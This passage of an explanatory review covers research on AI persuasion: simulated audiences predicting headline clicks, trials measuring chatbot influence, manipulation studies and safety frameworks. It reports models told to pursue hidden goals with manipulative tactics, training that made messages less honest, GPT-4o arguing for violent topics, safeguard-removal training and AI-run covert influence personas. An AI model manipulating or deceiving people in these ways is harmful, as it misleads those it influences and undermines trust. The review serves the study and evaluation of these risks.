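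Maiorano started with 1,695 tests and kept only those in which one headline clearly beat every other, so a publisher should expect to pick fewer winners among ordinary headlines. Upworthy's system for assigning headlines at random was faulty during part of 2013 and early 2014. Without the tests from that period, the generic reader's lead was 11.4 points for Gemini and 22.4 for GPT-4.1, though Gemini's lead in ranking all the headlines was no longer clearly different from zero. Gemini's generic reader also gave every headline the same score in 51 of the 188 tests.

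The experiment also tested only one panel of personas, and on data from Reddit, personas did better than the generic reader. When the task was to pick the most popular of several titles for the same image, the personas were right 40.3 percent of the time and the generic reader 30.2 percent. This evidence is weaker because Reddit didn't assign the titles at random, a post's success depends on when it appears, and Maiorano's records don't show how he chose the posts. But it is a reason not to conclude that personas always make predictions less accurate.

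Better personas might also predict more accurately. Jung and An mention two studies from 2026 in which simulated users, built from behavioural profiles or other data, matched the direction of past test results 70 to 80 percent of the time. Jung and An also report that the agents in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* were less accurate at predicting reactions to social media posts than a simple classifier based on the words in each post. Maiorano discloses a commercial interest in tools that simulate responses to marketing text, though his main result is unfavourable to one common version of them.

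### Training a model on past clicks

Jung and An used the same archive to compare prompting a small model, Qwen3-8B, with training it. They first asked the model which of two headlines readers would click. They then trained it on the results of earlier tests and had it predict later ones.

The training resembles the method that other researchers have used with survey answers, but with clicks in place of answers. Jung and An convert the click rates of the headlines in a test into shares that add up to one, and adjust the model's probabilities to reduce this penalty:

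penalty = sum over headlines of share × log(share / model's probability)

The penalty is zero when the probabilities match the shares. In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20 percent, while one that began "Batman has PTSD" had a rate of 0.27 percent. The shares are 1.20/1.47, or 82 percent, and 18 percent. If this pair were in the training data, a model that gave each headline 50 percent would therefore have to move towards the first. (The researchers actually kept the pair for testing. The trained model picked the winner, while the untrained one and Claude Opus 5.5 both picked the loser.)

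The table shows how often each method picked the winner in 2,892 pairs.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier based on words, trained on past tests | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with their results | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

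The trained model's advantage is too large to be due to chance, and a more capable model without that training still did worse. Part of the reason seems to be that models reproduce a common belief about what attracts readers. When prompted, Qwen3-8B tended to choose headlines with a question mark, but these lost more often than the alternatives. Opus 5.5 favored headlines without a question mark, but much too weakly. The trained model had learned from the clicks that headlines with a question mark do worse.

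These percentages apply to easy cases. From each test, Jung and An took the pair of headlines with the clearest difference in clicks, and a third of the tests had no clear enough pair. When the trained model had to pick the best headline from the whole set, usually about four, it was right 46.1 percent of the time. All the tests come from one publisher over about two years, so the model may have learned what worked on Upworthy in 2014 instead of what works in general.

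The archive contains no information about individual readers, so audience categories played no part in the 86.5 percent result. It also can't show whether different readers preferred different headlines. Jung and An tested a mixture of eight personas, with weights fitted to past results. On 600 of the pairs, the mixture was right 71.0 percent of the time, about the same as Opus 5.5 without any persona (70.2 percent).

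### When the reader's history helps

Jung and An's second dataset, which recorded the news articles people clicked, included information about individuals. Given only the articles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the clicked one 28.7 percent of the time and the trained model 31.0 percent, compared with 21.8 percent for guessing. When the researchers added the reader's past clicks, both improved by about nine points, to 38.1 and 40.2 percent. In a new sample of 3,000 cases, the trained model no longer had an advantage, scoring 38.1 percent to Sonnet's 38.6.

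This is the clearest gain from knowing the reader in any of these studies, but it came from the reader's own past behaviour, not from an audience category. Someone who has clicked on ten football stories will probably click on another, which helps a website decide what to show him. But a campaign with one policy has to choose between several ways of presenting it, and those clicks don't show which of two headlines for the same story would attract him more.

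Models did much worse at predicting how long people would watch a video. No method did much better than chance, and a viewer's history barely helped the trained model. This may be because the text describing a video contains little information about whether people will keep watching. Training did help with predicting likes on short videos. When both models had information from the video's frames, the trained model was right 78 percent of the time on 200 new videos, compared with 58 percent for Sonnet.

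A model trained on clicks will also learn to produce clicks, even when a campaign has a different goal. A misleading headline may attract readers who then resent the article. Upworthy's records can't show whether any article changed a reader's mind or whether the change lasted. To test forecasts of lasting persuasion, researchers would have to record the model's predictions and question the same people again weeks later. An early advantage can disappear, as it did in the 1951 experiment on trusted and distrusted sources.

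### When to use a simulated focus group

Political parties could try out slogans on a simulated audience in an afternoon. La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) describes how this tempts Spanish parties trying to win over undecided voters. It suggests that a model can indicate fairly well which of two slogans will get the stronger reaction, but warns that a forecast that doubles the size of an effect is worthless where a few votes decide a province's last seat.

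The warning is sound, but the claim about slogans is too strong. Ashokkumar and colleagues' main result covers experiments on many subjects, not pairs of similar slogans from one party. Even Opus 5.5 picked the wrong headline in more than a quarter of the Upworthy pairs, although the differences within those pairs were unusually large.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness* distinguishes between using simulated audiences to explore ideas, to replace a human sample in a comparison, and to predict how a population will respond to something new. A party risks little by exploring ideas with a simulated focus group. If one simulated voter misreads a slogan, staff can recheck the wording, and they lose only a few minutes if the problem turns out to be imaginary. Replacing a human sample requires evidence that the simulation gets comparisons right, and predicting votes also requires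 evidence about behaviour.

A party can also combine the simulation with a human pretest. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated responses are unreliable as a replacement for people, and mainly studies how to use a model's predictions alongside human data. Even a mediocre model could help considerably. In the earlier example of a pretest with about 625 people per message, only a fifth of the variance in the estimates came from real differences between messages, so the estimates correlated with the true effects at √0.2, or about 0.45. A simulated audience whose forecasts had the same correlation would be as good at picking messages as the pretest.

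If the forecasts and the pretest made unrelated errors, using both would be as accurate as doubling the pretest to 1,250 people per message. The message picked as the best of ten would then beat the average by about 0.9 points instead of 0.7. At $2.50 per person, the price in the simulated Senate campaign, the forecasts would be worth about $1,560 per message.

The party would first need to know that the correlation is 0.45 for its own kind of message, and that the forecasts are scaled down to a realistic size. It can learn both only from past tests on real people. An American campaign with an archive of tested advertisements could check both fairly easily. A propagandist writing for a closed country usually has no such archive, and he can learn little from the high correlations in American survey experiments about how much to trust a simulated villager or soldier.

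## How is the influence capability of a language model measured?

Campaigns want to know which of their messages will work best. AI developers and governments want to know a language model's influence capability, which is how far it could change people's beliefs or behaviour if somebody used it for that purpose. Researchers measure influence capability in four main ways.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
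|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial on people | How far the model changes beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control group | Whether people would listen to the model outside a paid study |
| Simulated target | How far the model changes the answers of another model | Whether people would react in the same way |
| Rating of text by people or models | How persuasive the text seems | Whether it changes anyone's mind |
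| Test of attempts | How often the model tries to persuade someone of something harmful | Whether the attempt would succeed |

### Conversations with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these trials, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged between two and ten messages with one of the models, which argued for the statement, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

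A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. Tests of single messages, such as the 2024 experiment on tailoring, may therefore understate how persuasive a model can be. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers varied several features of the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

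| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

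The reward model, a second program trained on earlier conversations, predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the participant most. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. That made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so rules that cover only the largest models would miss some very persuasive ones.

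The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size but differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The difference between their results was larger than the 3.19 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect. In some conditions, the models received the person's initial rating, a written explanation of it, and nine demographic and political facts. This is much better information than an audience category provides, but no method of using it added as much as a point.

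More persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more factual claims. Across the eight persuasion strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so this doesn't prove that the extra claims caused the increase in persuasion.

Fact-checking software, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to concentrate on information and 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling a version of Llama to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

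### AI against debaters and canvassers

A 10-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares several leading models with people paid to argue against opinions held by strangers online. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

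The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them returned for a second study after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
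| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation because the researchers assigned the limit at random. But the limit changed message length, delay and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which of them matters.

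The AI had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders, of between 3.3 and 9.0 points, in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. The results gave no good reason to use human persuaders for any subgroup. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the statement, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to move.

The team also measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

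The ratio is less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence, because the canvassers' effect is small and could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. If the difference is right, the AI was between about 2.3 and 11 times as effective as the canvassers. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or presence. To compare the AI more fairly with ordinary fundraising, the canvassers would need to speak to people.

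Most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A trial that stopped after the conversation would have correctly measured the AI's immediate capability but not its lasting influence.

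### Manipulation in three countries

Persuasion by good evidence is often harmless, so some researchers try to measure manipulation separately. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

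Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group discussed it with a model that had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another group's model had the same goal but was not instructed to manipulate and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers then asked participants for their final opinion and offered them choices that seemed real, such as investing part of a bonus or donating it to a campaign group.

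One study distinguishes propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. In the conversations about policy, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal of influencing people. But people in the two groups changed their minds about equally often. Counting manipulative replies would therefore have poorly predicted how many people the model influenced.

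Success also varied with the tactic. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when the model appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

The effects varied by subject and country. The model did best on investments and worst on supplements, where one version strengthened people's existing beliefs less than the cards did. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests a model only on British voters could easily misjudge its effect on Indian investors.

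These results are harder to compare with those of the political trials because the information cards favored the same side as the model. The study therefore measured how much the model added to the effect of reading the cards, not its effect compared with no message. The result for supplements may be weak partly because the supplement cards, which consisted of reviews from a fictional focus group, were unusually persuasive.

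### Persuading another model

Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into violence, and human trials are expensive, so many safety tests replace the person with a second language model. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) describes two such tests that OpenAI has used. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to hand over money, and in MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a particular word.

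Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis, gave models personas and had "convincers" argue with "skeptics". Each skeptic answered questions about a statement before and after, which produced two sets of probabilities, P and Q. The thesis measures persuasion by the distance between them:

distance = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If a skeptic moves from a 30 percent chance of agreeing to 60 percent, the distance is about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A move from 60 percent to 30 gets the same score, so a high score alone doesn't show whether the convincer's argument persuaded the skeptic or backfired.

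Roy considered human skeptics ideal but, citing limits on time and resources, did not check the results on people. Roy instead assumes that models approximate human beliefs because they learn from human writing. This is a weak basis for a safety test because simulated audiences often overstate agreement and effects. The test will make every convincer look dangerous if the simulated skeptics are too agreeable, and it may make a dangerous one look harmless if safety training has made the skeptics resist.

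### Training on a simulated audience

Researchers can also use a simulated target to make a model more persuasive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini explained their reactions and picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and, in one of their two methods, also on the personas' explanations.

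Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. The table shows the results for the method that used the explanations. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in wins (points) | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
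| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training usually made the messages more popular and less honest, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pair of examples, the trained model's message described a watch case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. But Llama's social media posts became more accurate, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

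The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales from one training method with a 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing from another. The 14.0 percent is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading messages per 1,000 to 26.

El and Zou checked one result with human participants, who compared sales messages from Llama before and after training. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, very close to the 55.9 percent among simulated customers. The simulated customers were therefore a good guide to what people said they would buy, at least in this task. El and Zou didn't run the same check for elections or social media, which are closer to propaganda.

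### Rating how persuasive a text seems

OpenAI's ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to change their minds. A model writes a reply to one of these posts, and people rate how persuasive it is compared with replies by human users. The test is quick and compares models directly with people, but it measures perceived effectiveness, which did little better than chance at predicting the more effective of two messages in O'Keefe's review. The raters also aren't the people whose opinions the reply was meant to change, so the test can't show whether a reply suits the person it was written for.

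Using a model as the judge is cheaper still. Kowal and colleagues tested this by asking models to write with different degrees of persuasiveness and having an evaluator guess the degree. GPT-4o separated attempts to persuade from other text with 86 percent accuracy, but when there were 100 degrees, it guessed the right one only 2 percent of the time. It tended to give the same few scores, such as 85, whatever degree the writing model had been asked for. An evaluator like this can help find persuasive text, but it is too imprecise to determine which of two models is slightly more persuasive.

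### Will the model try?

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which Kowal's team introduced, measures whether a language model tries to persuade. A test of persuasive effect alone would miss the difference between a model that refuses to argue for terrorism and an equally eloquent but less safe one that agrees. The evaluation covers 600 statements, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. Researchers instruct the model to persuade a simulated user who disagrees, and a second model classifies each reply as an attempt or not. The test counts refusals separately.

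The simulated user does not have to reproduce human susceptibility accurately for this purpose, because it only has to keep the conversation going. The classifier agreed with the majority view of three human judges on 84 percent of messages.

GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 topics that almost everyone would consider harmful, such as mass murder and human trafficking. It refused every direct request to help with the same acts. Its safeguards apparently worked much better against requests for help with violence than against requests to talk someone else into it. After further training designed to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused on these topics.

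Attempt rates can change quickly between versions, so developers need to repeat the test for each release. FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the work, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that attempts fell sharply in newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic after it showed the companies its results. But in its February 2026 update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

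A low attempt rate is also less reassuring about ordinary politics. A propagandist can ask for an article against a tax or a trade agreement, which any useful writing assistant will write, and rarely needs a model to defend murder. The harm may come from who publishes the article and under what name.

### How results enter safety rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and the safeguards required when a model reaches a threshold. Persuasion was originally a tracked capability, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as a medium risk. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the tracked categories, so a high score in a persuasion trial no longer triggered safeguards under the framework. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules on how models should behave, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

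The best argument for the change is that the framework is meant for severe harms that happen suddenly or can't be undone, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Influence usually builds slowly, which gives society time to respond. But the argument is less convincing for a close election, since a small effect in the final week could decide the result and nobody would rerun the vote. Investigations of misuse also begin only after the misuse has started, and can't cover models that people download and run themselves.

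In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results in that model's card.

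That judgement goes far beyond the data. The experiments measured what people did with a small bonus and some fictional funds, because causing serious harm would be unethical. They can show that one model influences people more than another, but the company still has to decide how large an effect in such a study would imply severe harm in the real world.

European rules also depend on consequences. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. A definition based on outcomes makes sense for deciding whether someone has broken the law, but it is harder to apply before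 release, when no outcomes exist. The team therefore argues for testing a model's tactics too, although the tactics predicted outcomes poorly in its own study.

### Why real operations look weaker

The public record doesn't show AI-assisted propaganda obviously succeeding, even if a model can out-argue world champion debaters. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert influence operations that had used its models, and judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media and to decide when they should like, share or comment. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

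These reports are useful because developers can see what propagandists type, which outsiders can't. But they cover only operations that developers discovered on their own services, so they may miss the most careful ones. Developers also usually measure views and interactions, not whether anyone changed their mind. They have some interest in reporting that they stopped an operation before it did much damage, just as firms like GoLaxy have an interest in claiming great success.

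In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a pro-Russian news site before and after it began using AI to rewrite articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. In this case, AI seems to have made propaganda easier to produce without making each article more persuasive.

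Capability is how much a model can influence someone who takes part in a conversation with it. The total effect also depends on reach, which is how many people take part, and on how long the change lasts. In a hypothetical example, a propagandist contacts a million people. A chatbot persuades 10 percent of those who finish a long conversation with it, but only 2,000 people do, so it persuades 200. A video persuades only 1 percent of its viewers, but 500,000 people watch it, so it persuades 5,000. Doubling the chatbot's capability would add 200 people, while getting a tenth of the million to finish a conversation with it would raise its total to 10,000.

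Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure. The conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Few strangers will spend that long discussing trade policy with an anonymous account.

This limit could weaken. The same study cites reports, including a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic, that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations. It also notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A foreign propagandist has to find an audience for a chatbot, but a company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. Even a slightly biased model with that many users could have a larger total effect than a very persuasive model that almost nobody talks to.
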